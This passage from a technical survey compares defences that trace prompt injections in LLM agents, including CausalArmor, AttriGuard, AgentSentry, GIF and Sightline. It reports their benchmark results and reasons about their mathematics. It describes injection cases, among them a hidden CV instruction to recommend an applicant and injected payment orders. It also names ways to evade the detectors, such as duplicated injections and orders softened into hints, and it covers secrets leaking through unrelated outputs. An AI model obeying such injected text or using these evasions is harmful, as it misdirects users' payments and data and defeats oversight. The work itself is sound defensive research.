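Suppose the agent would pay an attacker with probability 0.8 and answer the user with probability 0.2. With the imagined results, these probabilities would be 0.01 and 0.99. The control effect is log(0.8/0.01), or about 4.4, for the payment and log(0.2/0.99), or about −1.6, for the answer. The control potency is 0.8 × 4.4 − 0.2 × 1.6, or about 3.2. If the rewriting changed neither probability, the potency would be zero.

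The definition of potency affects how AttriGuard rewrites text. A program could remove exactly the words that caused a suspicious call only if those words had already been identified. AttriGuard therefore weakens anything that might steer the agent, without using the proposed call.

It computes neither quantity while the agent is running, since commercial models often don't reveal the probabilities. Instead, it tests whether each proposed call survives a second run. An auxiliary model, GPT-4.1-mini, first rewrites the tool results:

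- It turns structured data into sentences, so `{"amount": 100, "to": "X"}` becomes "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X."
- It changes direct address into reported speech, so an order to forward a file becomes a remark that, according to the text, someone should forward the file.
- At the strictest setting, it also weakens claims of necessity. A sentence saying that a payment is required for the task becomes a report that the text claims the payment is relevant.

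The agent's model then receives the user's request, its own earlier actions and the rewritten results, and chooses its next step again. Keeping the earlier actions fixed prevents small differences in planning from building up between the two runs. The original call survives if the second run calls the same tool with the same arguments. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the call doesn't survive, the program blocks it and warns the agent about a possible injection.

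The rewritten text is used only for this test. In the absence of attacks, the agent completed 61.8% of tasks when it worked directly from the rewritten text, compared with 70.6% under the normal design, because rewriting can damage details that the agent needs.

AttriGuard would probably allow the invoice payment, because the account number survives the rewriting. It would also allow the payment if the invoice were forged and gave a fraudster's account number. The AttriGuard paper excludes cases in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine the action or argument that the attacker wants. If a call passes the test, then, the agent would have made it even if the tool results hadn't told it to, but the content of those results may still have determined everything in the call.

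### Attack success, completed tasks and cost

The table shows how both defences performed on AgentDojo against one attack, which poses as an important message from the user. Each pair of figures gives the result without the defence, then with it. The last column compares running times under attack. For AttriGuard, these times come from a related attack that also names the tools to call.

| Defence and agent's model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack | Time under attack |
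|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.5% → 0.6% | 53.6% → 56.3% | 2.0 times |
| CausalArmor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.3% → 0.0% | 89.4% → 82.5% | 1.5 times |
| CausalArmor, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% | 1.4 times |
| AttriGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.0% → 0.0% | 57.6% → 67.4% | 2.8 times |
| AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B | 22.1% → 0.0% | 59.8% → 54.3% | 2.9 times |

CausalArmor lowered the share of tasks completed by the two strongest models by six or seven percentage points, a larger drop than the paper's description of preserved utility suggests. Without attacks, it increased running time by 22–30%. In another benchmark, DoomArena, the attacker is a model that reads the conversation and changes a shop's database accordingly. On that benchmark, CausalArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of tasks completed fell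 from 73.6% to 71.0%.

In tests with four fixed kinds of attack, AttriGuard stopped every attack, but with Llama it roughly doubled the tokens the agent used. In the same tests, CaMeL also stopped every attack but completed only 37–38% of the ordinary tasks and took several times as long as AttriGuard. The comparison favours AttriGuard somewhat, because its designers removed 62 of the 944 attack cases as outside its scope.

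In another test, an attacker who knew the defence could try up to 200 versions of an injection in each of 61 cases. Against AttriGuard, the attacker succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Against the other defences, the attacker succeeded in between 15 and 50 cases. All the successful attacks on AttriGuard got the agent to visit a particular website. The attacker had reduced the order to a hint that more information was available there, which still gave the agent a reason to visit after AttriGuard rewrote the input.

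*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that repairs the agent's context and lets it continue. After a tool result arrives, the program replays the agent's next decision both with the user's request and with a fixed question in its place. The question asks the model whether the tool result contains text meant to control the agent and, if so, to quote it. The program then removes the quoted passages and replays both versions. If the planned action disappears in the version with the user's request, and the answers to the fixed question also indicate control, the agent continues from the cleaned text. AgentSentry also checks for a gradual shift over three successive tool results. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against it, and agents completed 76.1% of tasks under attack, averaged over three models.

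Zhang and colleagues also retested the other two defences with GPT-4o. The last column shows how often each one intervened in a task without an attack.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Unnecessary interventions |
|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | 12.2% | 57.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0.0% | 2.1% |

CausalArmor often intervenes unnecessarily, as the invoice example suggests it would, because ordinary tasks often take their details from a tool result. AttriGuard let through 9.3% of the attacks that name the tools to call, although its designers had reported none. The designers of a rival defence ran this comparison, and the different models and choice of cases may explain the gap.

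### The choice of replacement

CausalArmor removes the email and finds that the payment depends on it, while AttriGuard rewrites the email and would probably find that the payment stays the same. Each result is correct for the comparison that method makes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe deleting a source or replacing it with a placeholder as a design choice, and for an auditor this choice partly determines which question the test answers.

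Trying only one replacement value can also miss a use that another value would reveal. Suppose an agent may approve orders of up to 100 euros and approves one for 40. Changing the amount to 60 leaves the decision the same, but changing it to 400 reverses it. In the *Sightline* study, Xu and colleagues tried several replacement values on outputs that the model Qwen3-8B was very confident about. In 84 cases where the model did use the input, the standard replacement value left the output the same but another value changed it. Leave-one-out reported only 46.4% of these uses, and ContextCite 61.9%.

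Removal also fails when the model would probably have given the same output anyway. If the output has a probability of at least *q* both with and without the input, the leave-one-out score can be at most (1 − *q*)/*q*. For *q* = 0.99, this limit is about 0.01, the same as the score of "Have a good weekend". An email confirming an order could score this low if the model would approve the order by default, even though a reader might reasonably say that the approval reflects the email.

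### When the same input gives a different action

Rerunning an agent can also produce a different action by chance. If an agent proposes a certain call in 80% of runs on the same prompt, a rerun with no input changed will lack that call 20% of the time. Distinguishing a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.8 with reasonable confidence takes about 200 runs of each version. AttriGuard does one rerun per step, and AgentSentry replays each version of a decision once.

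Always choosing the most probable token reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it, because a provider may send identical requests to different machines or software. Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If each legitimate call had a 1% chance of failing AttriGuard's test, a task with 18 calls would have about a 17% chance of losing at least one. On AgentDojo's travel tasks, which can require that many calls, AttriGuard reduced task completion by roughly 20% with Llama. The AttriGuard paper attributes the drop to differences between the original and second runs.

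The leave-one-out score avoids this problem by evaluating an action that already exists. But CausalArmor computes the score with a substitute model, so it measures which inputs the substitute would have relied on. With substitutes of more than 12 billion parameters, CausalArmor stopped nearly all attacks on Gemini 3 Pro. This result supports using substitutes to detect injections, but doesn't show that their scores for each input match those of the agent's model.

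### Two copies of one account number

Leave-one-out and NeuroTaint both handle duplicated text poorly because they test one source at a time. Suppose the printer sends the same invoice twice, so the account number appears in two emails. The probabilities in this example are also invented.

| Emails in the prompt | Probability of the same payment | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.98 | – |
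| Only the first | 0.98 | 0 |
| Only the second | 0.98 | 0 |
| Neither | about 10⁻²⁰ | 46 |

Leave-one-out gives each email a score of zero, although the payment could not have happened without at least one of them. Xu and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the copies are interchangeable and the output depends only on whether at least one is present. Removing the emails in pairs would detect their effect here, but it would fail if there were a third copy. A prompt with 98 sources has 4,753 pairs, and the number of larger groups grows very quickly.

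They also measured the effect by adding copies of a value to prompts whose outputs contained that value. Each prompt also had an unrelated passage, which a good method should score lower than the value's original position. AUROC is the percentage probability that it does so, where 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect ranking. Across four models, leave-one-out scored 92.9–96.6 without extra copies and 54.0–68.8 with two. ContextCite fell to 64.9–90.4. It probably did better because its random subsets sometimes leave out all the copies together. Replacing the original value with a different one, instead of removing it, still scored 88.3–91.8, perhaps because the new value contradicted the copies.

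An attacker could exploit this weakness in CausalArmor by putting the same order into two tool results. Both tool results and the user's request would then score near zero. With the default margin, CausalArmor flags a tool result only if its score is higher than the request's, so the outcome would depend on small random differences. A larger margin would flag both tool results, but also more harmless ones. Kim and colleagues argue that splitting an attack across several texts is difficult because one passage usually has to trigger the action. That argument doesn't apply to copies, since each copy can contain the whole order.

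AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results together, so a copy of an instruction in one result cannot hide the effect of a copy in another. But this doesn't show an auditor which result led to the call. AttriGuard also leaves the agent's earlier messages unchanged in the second run, so if the agent has already repeated an injected instruction in its reasoning, as in the landlord example, that copy remains.

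### Changing the model's internal state

Researchers can also keep the prompt fixed and change the numbers the model computes from it. In activation patching, they copy the internal state at one layer and token position from one run into the same point in another, then let the model continue. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Readable Before Actionable* to study where in the model an injected command starts to affect the choice of tool.

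The first experiment tested whether a model's internal state shows if a text is an instruction or only data. For example, "Calculate 24 plus 76" is an instruction after "Execute this request" but data after "Summarize this note". A simple classifier that read the internal state of Qwen-2.5-7B distinguished the two with an AUROC of 92.4, even when quotation marks appeared with one role in the training data and the other in the test data. A classifier given only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 50.8.

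The next experiment used pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and the other for a calculation. Yu and colleagues took the model's internal state on one prompt and copied into the other only the component along the direction that separates instructions from data. Copying this component between layers 8 and 16 of the model's 28 never changed which tool the model chose. Copying it between layers 18 and 22 changed the choice in 82–98% of cases, while copying everything except this component changed it in only 4–7%. The information about instructions and data was therefore present in earlier layers than those where changing it strongly affected the action.

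Both prompts in each pair were genuine user requests, so both were instructions, but they needed different tools. The result shows that changes along this direction can switch the tool, but not that the model normally chooses a tool by distinguishing instructions from data.

Experiments on AgentDojo used more realistic injections. Inserting the layer-20 state from a run in which the agent obeyed an injection into runs in which it had resisted made the agent obey in 65.4% of them. After the opposite swap, the agent still obeyed in only 15.2% of the runs in which it had originally obeyed. These swaps transfer the whole state, so they show where the decision can be changed but not what in the state changes it.

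In another test on 96 attacks, the researchers weakened a component associated with obeying injections. Weakening it at the last token before the action reduced the attack success rate from 84.4% to 31.3%, and weakening it on the injected text reduced the rate to 28.1%. Weakening it at a random position hardly changed the rate.

Copies can also make tests inside the model unreliable. In runs with at least three steps, 38.6% of attacks succeeded when the researchers edited the last token at layer 20, compared with 84.1% at layer 24. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 held the success rate to 32.3% over all runs. By layer 24, the model was paying more attention to the markers around the tool output, which suggests that it was reading the injected text again. A test at one position could therefore miss influence that reaches the action from another.

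Which direction worked also depended on where the text came from. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs reduced attacks in similar outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on attacks through Slack messages or stored memory. On Llama-3.1-8B, a fixed direction didn't reduce attacks that adapted to the defence.

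## Geometric Information Flow: measuring sensitivity inside the model

The result of a rerun depends on what replaces the input. Geometric Information Flow (GIF) needs no replacement because it measures, in bits, how strongly the model's next token responds to tiny random changes in an input. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) proposes this measure as an alternative to labels that can only be present or absent.

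In their example, an employer's agent screens job applications. Its system prompt instructs it to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. One applicant's CV lists two years of JavaScript, some Python and a bachelor's degree. It also contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant regardless of the criteria, at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. GIF attributes 82 bits of flow into the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the system prompt and 16 to the remaining text, whereas conservative merge would not distinguish the three.

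### From a small change to a number of bits

Štorek and colleagues take the embeddings of one passage (the model's initial lists of numbers for its tokens), add a small random amount to every number, and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The random amounts *U* follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the altered prompt, and *Y* is a token drawn from them. The quantity they want is the mutual information between the two:

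I(*U*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *U*).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is the uncertainty about the next token for someone who doesn't know the random change. The second is the average uncertainty for someone who does. If the change has no effect on the token, the terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

An exact calculation would have to average the model's output over all possible changes. Štorek and colleagues approximate it in five steps:

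1. The Jacobian *J* is a matrix of slopes. For a small change *u*, the product *Ju* approximates the change in the model's final internal state, from which it computes the next token.
2. The model multiplies that state by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit. The logits therefore change by about *WJu*.
3. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities *p*. The Fisher matrix *F* = diag(*p*) − *pp*ᵀ describes how strongly the probabilities respond. For a logit change *v*, the number *v*ᵀ*Fv* is the variance of the entries of *v*, with each token weighted by its probability. Adding the same amount to every logit gives zero, because softmax ignores such a change.
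4. Combining these gives *M* = *J*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*FWJ*, the Fisher pullback. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new probabilities is about ½ *u*ᵀ*Mu*.
5. A simpler channel then takes the model's place. It multiplies *U* by a matrix *A* for which *A*ᵀ*A* = *M*, and adds normally distributed noise. A small change is about as easy to detect at the output of this channel as at the output of the model.

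The mutual information of the simpler channel has an exact formula, which is the GIF score:

GIF = ½ log det(*I* + τ*M*) = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ).

Each λᵢ is an eigenvalue of *M* and measures how sensitive the output is to changes in one direction. The logarithms are base two, so the score is in bits.

Since log(1 + *x*) is never more than *x*, the score is at most (τ/2) · tr *M*, where the trace tr *M* is the sum of the eigenvalues. In practice, the software estimates this trace with a method called Hutch++, which draws random vectors *z* and computes *z*ᵀ*Mz*, whose average is the trace. Each draw takes two passes through the model. Computing the full Jacobian would take one backward pass for every number in the model's internal state, which is 5,376 passes for Gemma 4 31B.

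*Sightline*, by Xu and colleagues, uses a model small enough to follow by hand. It takes one number *x* as input and has two possible output tokens, which could stand for "approve" and "reject". The logit of "approve" is 20*x* and the logit of "reject" is 0. If *p* is the probability of "approve", then *M* = 400 · *p*(1 − *p*). At *x* = 0, both tokens have probability one half, so *M* is 100, and with τ = 0.01 the score is 0.5 bits.

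With τ = 1, the formula gives 3.3 bits, although a choice between two tokens can carry at most one bit. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, so the CV's score of 82 must either combine several output tokens or exceed what the output could carry. The comparison between 82, 27 and 16 is therefore more informative than the numbers themselves. These scores also measure something different from the bits in Newsome, McCamant and Song's work, which counted the values an attacker could produce.

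### What the theorem guarantees

Štorek and colleagues prove that GIF is locally sound:

I(*U*; *Y*) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The term o(τ) is an error that becomes negligible compared with τ as τ shrinks. The proof first compares the altered probabilities with the original ones instead of with their average over all changes, which can only increase the result. It then averages ½ *u*ᵀ*Mu* over the random changes, which gives (τ/2) · tr *M*. The last step replaces the trace with the logarithmic formula, and the difference between the two shrinks with τ².

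The proof assumes local regularity, meaning that within some radius *r* of the passage's embeddings, the error of the approximation *Ju* is at most *K* times the square of the size of the change. Ordinary smooth functions meet this condition for some *r* and *K*. But the theorem doesn't give their values for any real model, so an auditor can't tell from a score how small the changes must be for the bound to hold.

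A computer check of the proof in Lean establishes that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it doesn't verify any deployed model. The accuracy of Hutch++ is also an assumption, because no Lean proof of it exists. The published guarantee requires 181 draws to estimate the trace within 10% with 95% probability.

Rougher estimates are enough for ranking inputs. Štorek and colleagues compared Hutch++ with the exact calculation for 150 output tokens from AgentDojo. Depending on the setting, the relative error in the scores was 36% to 63%, but their rank correlation with the exact scores was 0.96 to 0.99. The main tests use only the ranking, so they don't show whether any particular number of bits is a good limit for a policy.

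### Finding the injected or private text

The tests use three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB contain prompt injections, and MSB focuses on attacks through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. AgentDAM tests whether an agent that uses a web browser discloses private information. The agents were six open models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families, with 8 to 120 billion parameters.

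For each action, GIF ranked the earlier tokens by their influence on it. The researchers knew which tokens belonged to an injected instruction or to private data, and calculated what share of the highest-ranked tokens these made up. If the method is useful, this share should be higher in runs where an attack succeeded or private data leaked than in other runs. The table shows how well the share separated the two kinds of run, as an AUROC averaged over the six models.

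| Method | AgentDojo, top 10 tokens | AgentDojo, top 50 | MSB, top 10 | MSB, top 50 | AgentDAM, top 10 | AgentDAM, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 82 | 91 | 87 | 92 | 67 | 75 |
| Plain gradient | 79 | 90 | 87 | 92 | 66 | 74 |
| RTBAS attention | 63 | 84 | 56 | 76 | 55 | 57 |

The paper's abstract describes GIF's recall without a judge as near-perfect. Measured by AUROC, which also accounts for false alarms, GIF did well on the two injection benchmarks but much worse on private data.

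The plain gradient method measures only how each input affects the logit of the token the model produced. It did almost as well as GIF, so the Fisher matrix added little here. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit in a different test. Liu and colleagues ranked tokens with two scores, one derived from the same matrix and the other based on the model's confidence. They then checked the rankings by removing tokens. These scores beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. They expect the whole distribution to matter most when several continuations are plausible, as in translating a difficult line of Dante. Tool calls often have few plausible continuations, which may be why the matrix helped less with agents.

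Štorek and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 pick out the influential tokens by reading the text. On samples from all three benchmarks, the average AUROC was 87 for GIF and 78 for GPT-5.5. The average cost for each agent model was $16 with GIF and $148 with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on runs by Gemma 4 31B, where successful attacks were rare and the injected passages were long.

### Adding a model as judge

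Influence from untrusted text isn't always harmful, since an email can legitimately supply an account number. Štorek and colleagues therefore combined GIF with a language model that judges each action. GIF selects the one to three passages that most influence the action. The judge receives the user's task, the action and these passages with a little of the surrounding text, then allows or denies the action.

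Four models served as judges, both with GIF's selection and with the full record of the run. Their scores with the selection were 0.97 to 1.22 times their scores with the full record. Qwen 3 8B improved most, and its F1 rose by 9–12%. With three highlighted passages, it matched GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB, and its tokens cost less than one eightieth as much.

Most of this saving comes from the cheaper judge. Selection reduced the number of tokens by a factor of at most 3.7, and by only 19–24% on AgentDAM, because that agent keeps little history. Computing the scores also takes time. When Xu and colleagues ran GIF, each call needed one forward pass plus eight rounds of recomputing and backward passes.

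GIF needs access to a model's internals, so for commercial models it too needs a substitute. To test one, Štorek and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to compute the scores for runs by Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B, and kept the same judge. No detection measure changed by more than 0.9 percentage points, even though GPT-OSS-120B is about 200 times as large as the substitute. The passages selected using the small model were evidently about as useful to the judge. As with CausalArmor's substitute, this doesn't show that individual inputs get the same scores as they would from the original model.

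Under AgentDojo's labels, a correct detection can count as an error. In one run, an injection contained an instruction to send the body of someone's email to an attacker's address. The agent wrote to that address but sent the details of a calendar event instead, which AgentDojo counts as a failed attack. GIF attributed 31% of the flow into the address to the injection, while RTBAS attributed the address mainly to harmless text.

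### Near zero for an input that decides the answer

At *x* = 1, the logit of "approve" is 20, so the two-token model chooses "approve" with a probability of about 0.999999998. *M* falls from 100 to about 8.2 × 10⁻⁷, although the input has the same effect on the logit as before. The input still completely determines the answer, because at *x* = −1 the model chooses "reject" with the same probability.

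The theorem still holds, because it concerns only very small changes. Getting from "approve" to "reject" takes a change of more than 1, which a random change with τ = 0.01 almost never reaches. With τ = 1, about 16% of random changes are that large, and the true mutual information is roughly 0.57 bits. The formula then gives 0.0000006 bits, about a million times too little, so it no longer provides an upper bound.

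Xu and colleagues prove that this happens in general:

tr *M* ≤ 2(1 − *p*ₘₐₓ) · ‖*WJ*‖².

Here *p*ₘₐₓ is the probability of the most likely token, and ‖*WJ*‖² is the sum of the squares of all the slopes from input to logits. As the model becomes certain, the first factor goes to zero, and so does the score unless the slopes grow enough to compensate. The plain gradient of the output's log-probability shrinks in the same way. In the two-token model, it is 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ at *x* = 1.

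The invoice payment could be such a case. If the model copies the 20-digit account number with near certainty, a slight change to the embedding of one digit hardly alters the probabilities. The printer's email may therefore get a very low GIF score, although its leave-one-out score was 46.

Even the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, can have this effect. Lowering it makes the probabilities more extreme without changing which token is most likely. The GIF score approaches zero as the temperature does, and in the limit the program always picks the most probable token.

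### Confident outputs in real programs

To find out how much this matters in practice, Xu and colleagues computed GIF scores for placeholders at real call sites and compared them with judgements of visible use. They divided the outputs into fifths by the model's confidence. In the most confident fifth, Qwen3-8B assigned less than 1% of the probability to other tokens. The table gives GIF's AUROC in that fifth for four models. An AUROC of 50 is chance.

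| Score | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF, next token only | 49.2 | 65.0 | 56.8 | 59.4 |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 62.5 | 75.3 | 69.2 | 66.7 |

The second row shows an adaptation by Xu and colleagues that improved GIF's accuracy on every model. They wrote all the implementations themselves, which could put rival methods at a disadvantage, but in this case they tried to strengthen one of those methods.

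A few used inputs with near-zero scores can force the threshold down for all other inputs. If an operator wants to drop the labels of low-scoring inputs but miss very few real uses, the threshold has to lie below the scores of the confident uses, and GIF can drop only the inputs below it. When Xu and colleagues allowed GIF to miss 5% of the used inputs on Qwen3-8B, it still reported 88.9% of the unused inputs. All its misses were in the most confident fifth, where it missed 27.4% of the used inputs. When misses were limited to about 1% at each call site, it dropped between 0.6% and 12.1% of the unused inputs on the four models.

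These results are compatible with GIF's success on AgentDojo. For any one output token, every input's score contains the same matrix *F*, so high confidence lowers all the scores together and can leave their order unchanged. Štorek and colleagues ranked the inputs to each action, while Xu and colleagues compared scores across thousands of calls. GIF is probably better at finding the passage that most influenced an action than at deciding whether a given passage had any influence.

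GIF, like leave-one-out, works less well when the prompt contains duplicated text. With two extra copies of a value in the prompt, the version of GIF summed over 32 tokens had an AUROC of only 62.6–73.7.

### Replacing a real word

Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (*Prompt Geometry*, 2026) tested whether the Fisher pullback predicts the effect of an actual edit. They took 200 messages they had written as imaginary bank customers and made 50 versions of each, replacing one token in each version. For every edit, they used *M* at the original message to predict the change in the model's next-token probabilities, then compared the prediction with the real change. They also added up the predictions along a straight line from the original embeddings to the edited ones. The table shows the rank correlation between the predicted and real changes.

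| Prediction | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the embeddings, without using the model | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Fisher pullback at the original message | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Fisher pullback along the whole line | 0.90 | 0.94 |

On Qwen3-0.6B, the measurement at the original message was hardly better than ignoring the model. Replacing one token moves the embedding too far for the slopes at the starting point to stay accurate. Following the line from the original embedding to the new one fixes this, but it requires computing the model's response to the edited message, and a single ordinary run on that message would give the exact answer.

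One message asked the bank to shut down a stolen card. Replacing "you" with the French "Vous" made the model answer in French, because its system prompt required it to use the customer's language. This edit changed the output more than any of the other 49. It ranked 26th in the prediction from the original message and second in the prediction along the line.

Štorek and colleagues also used Qwen3-0.6B, as their small substitute model. The two results don't conflict, because Cavanagh and colleagues compared different edits to one message, while GIF compares different passages and averages over all directions of change. A passage can rank high on average even if the score does little to predict the effect of a particular edit.

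### What a small score leaves open

The theorem covers arbitrarily small changes to the embeddings, most of which correspond to no text. A small score shows that the output is stable under those changes. Possible influence depends on what the output would be with other texts, and these differ from the recorded text by at least one whole token, which is not an arbitrarily small change. An attacker's text in the same place could therefore still affect the output, so a small score doesn't justify removing an untrusted label before an action such as a payment.

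A large score also doesn't prove that an input can affect the model's action. For example, the output may be sensitive to small changes in the embedding of the reminder switch, while the payment stays the same whether the switch is "on" or "off". Running the model with each setting would directly test whether the switch affects the payment.

Even a score of zero should be interpreted carefully when the input is secret. In another example from the GIF paper, an agent turns a user's private notes into a public comment that contains a neighbour's name but not the home address. GIF assigns the address zero flow, while attention in the model's last layer attributes 9% to it. Zero fits the absence of visible use and helps avoid a spurious label, but a secret can affect an output without appearing in it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put one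 of four PINs, or none, into the system prompt of Qwen3-8B with an instruction to keep it secret, then asked for lists of random numbers. By comparing how probable each list was under the five prompts, they identified the right prompt from a single output 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The rate stayed above 73% after they removed numbers that matched or closely resembled the PIN.

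Quantitative information flow, the field from which GIF takes its definition, traditionally measures how much an output reduces uncertainty about a real secret. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du et al., 2024) applied this idea by estimating how much a model's answer reveals about the text placed before a question. Trying many real texts was slow, so Liu, Du and colleagues used the trace of a Fisher matrix as an estimate instead, which was about 70 times faster. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, the rank correlation between the fast and slow estimates was 0.76 for open questions but only 0.47 for yes-or-no questions, whose answers programs often use to choose a branch.

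Other researchers have measured leakage over the secret values. A random two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of uncertainty. In tests for *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), the most revealing of 18 prompts reduced that uncertainty to 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) relates leakage to the number of queries an attack needs. If each answer reveals half a bit about a hidden property, an attacker needs at least 14 queries to reduce the error rate to 1%.

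These measurements cover real alternatives, so they bear more directly on possible influence than a GIF score does. But they require a list of possible secrets, and the results depend on the prompts. In the tests with two-digit secrets, requests for lists of numbers revealed the most, while open-ended requests revealed almost nothing.

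## Sightline: attention as evidence of use

GIF's score can fall almost to zero when a model is confident, even for an input that determined the output. Attention weights don't have this weakness, because the model computes them before the output probabilities. Sightline, a tool that Xu and colleagues released in November 2026, uses attention to estimate which inputs a model visibly used in a recorded call. It also limits how many used inputs it misses on average.

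Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention shows which inputs a model used. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the attention weights of language-processing models were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could give the same prediction. Xu and colleagues use attention to support a narrower claim about where information can travel inside the model. Sightline separately uses a classifier trained on examples to determine whether the model used that information.

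### Reading mass

Each attention layer contains several heads, which compute their own attention weights. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, or 1,152 heads in all. In a given head, let *a*ₜᵢ be the weight that position *t* gives to an earlier position *i*. The weights at position *t* add up to 1. If an input such as the printer's email occupies the set of positions *S*, its reading mass is

*m*ₜ(*S*) = Σ *a*ₜᵢ, summed over the positions *i* in *S*.

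Sightline computes reading mass at every position from which the model predicts an output token. It runs the model once on the recorded prompt and output together, without generating a new answer. Suppose that, as the model predicts part of the account number, one head gives weights of 0.5 and 0.2 to two tokens of that number in the email and a total of 0.01 to the rest of the email. The email's reading mass for that head and position is 0.71.

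### How much one head can pass on

Let *x*ᵢ be the model's list of numbers at position *i*. An attention head multiplies it by one matrix to get a value, *v*ᵢ = *W*ᵥ*x*ᵢ, and by another to get a key, *k*ᵢ = *W*ₖ*x*ᵢ. Position *t* has a query, *q*ₜ. The better *q*ₜ matches *k*ᵢ, the more weight position *i* gets. This weight, *a*ₜᵢ, is proportional to exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ᵢ / √*d*), where *d* is the length of the key. The head then averages the values with these weights, *ō*ₜ = Σ *a*ₜᵢ*v*ᵢ, and outputs *o*ₜ = *W*ₒ*ō*ₜ.

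A small change to *x*ₛ at an earlier position *s* can affect this output in two ways:

- It changes the value *v*ₛ, which has the weight *a*ₜₛ in the average. The output therefore changes at the rate *a*ₜₛ*W*ₒ*W*ᵥ.
- It changes the key *k*ₛ, and with it the weights. If the match with the query improves by a small amount ε, the weight of *s* rises by *a*ₜₛ(1 − *a*ₜₛ)ε, and every other weight falls by *a*ₜᵢ*a*ₜₛε. Together, these changes move the average by *a*ₜₛ(*v*ₛ − *ō*ₜ)ε.

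Adding the two effects gives

∂*o*ₜ/∂*x*ₛ = *a*ₜₛ *W*ₒ [*W*ᵥ + (*v*ₛ − *ō*ₜ) *q*ₜᵀ*W*ₖ / √*d*].

The expression contains the factor *a*ₜₛ, so its size is at most *a*ₜₛ*c*ₜₛ, where *c*ₜₛ depends on the sizes of the matrices and vectors. If the attention weight is 0.01 and *c*ₜₛ is 5, a change of size 0.1 at position *s* moves the head's output by at most about 0.005. If the weight is zero, the change does not affect the head's output. These results hold to first order, meaning for changes small enough that the slope describes their effect.

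### From one head to the whole model

Apart from attention, a standard model processes each position separately. Xu and colleagues can therefore extend the bound from layer to layer. Let θⱼ be an upper limit on how sensitive position *j* is to small changes in the input *S*. Before the first layer, θⱼ is 1 for positions in *S* and 0 elsewhere. Each layer then updates it:

new θⱼ = Λⱼθⱼ + ρⱼ Σ *a*ⱼᵢ*c*ⱼᵢθᵢ, summed over all heads and all earlier positions *i*.

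The term Λⱼθⱼ accounts for sensitivity already present at the position, and the sum accounts for sensitivity the attention heads bring in from other positions. Λⱼ and ρⱼ are upper bounds on how much the rest of the layer can amplify each part.

This works like taint tracking with amounts instead of marks. Suppose the input is at position 1, the model predicts the output at position 3, and Λ, ρ and *c* are all 1. Position 2 attends to position 1 with a weight of 0.5 in the first layer, and position 3 attends to position 2 with a weight of 0.4 in the second. If position 3 never attends to position 1 directly, its θ after two layers is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If either weight were zero, θ would be zero too.

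By the theorem, θ is an upper bound on the true sensitivity at every position and layer, and the sensitivity is zero if no chain of attention weights leads from the input to the output. In that case, GIF's measure of flow is also zero. Xu and colleagues checked this proof and those of their other results in Lean.

By itself, the theorem almost never lets an auditor drop a label, because a standard model gives every earlier token at least a tiny weight. The bound may also be very loose after dozens of layers, since the constants multiply. Xu and colleagues use the theorem to justify measuring attention, not to decide individual cases. Sightline measures only direct attention from output positions to the input. On Qwen3-8B, this direct route accounted for a median of 71% of the effect of removing an input, and adding two-step routes didn't make the tool more accurate.

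### Much attention without use

An upper limit on an input's effect doesn't show that the input had any effect. If *W*ₒ*W*ᵥ is zero, a head adds nothing to the output wherever it attends. Two heads with the same attention can also cancel each other's effects exactly.

Real models contain heads that do almost nothing on most text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that appears to become active only after an apostrophe. The rest of the time, it attends to the marker at the start of the text, whose value vector is tiny, so the head adds very little. The same pattern can have a different function. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied image models in which many positions attend to a single one. In some heads this suppressed the head's output, while in others it sent shared information to many positions,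 and the attention weights alone did not distinguish the two.

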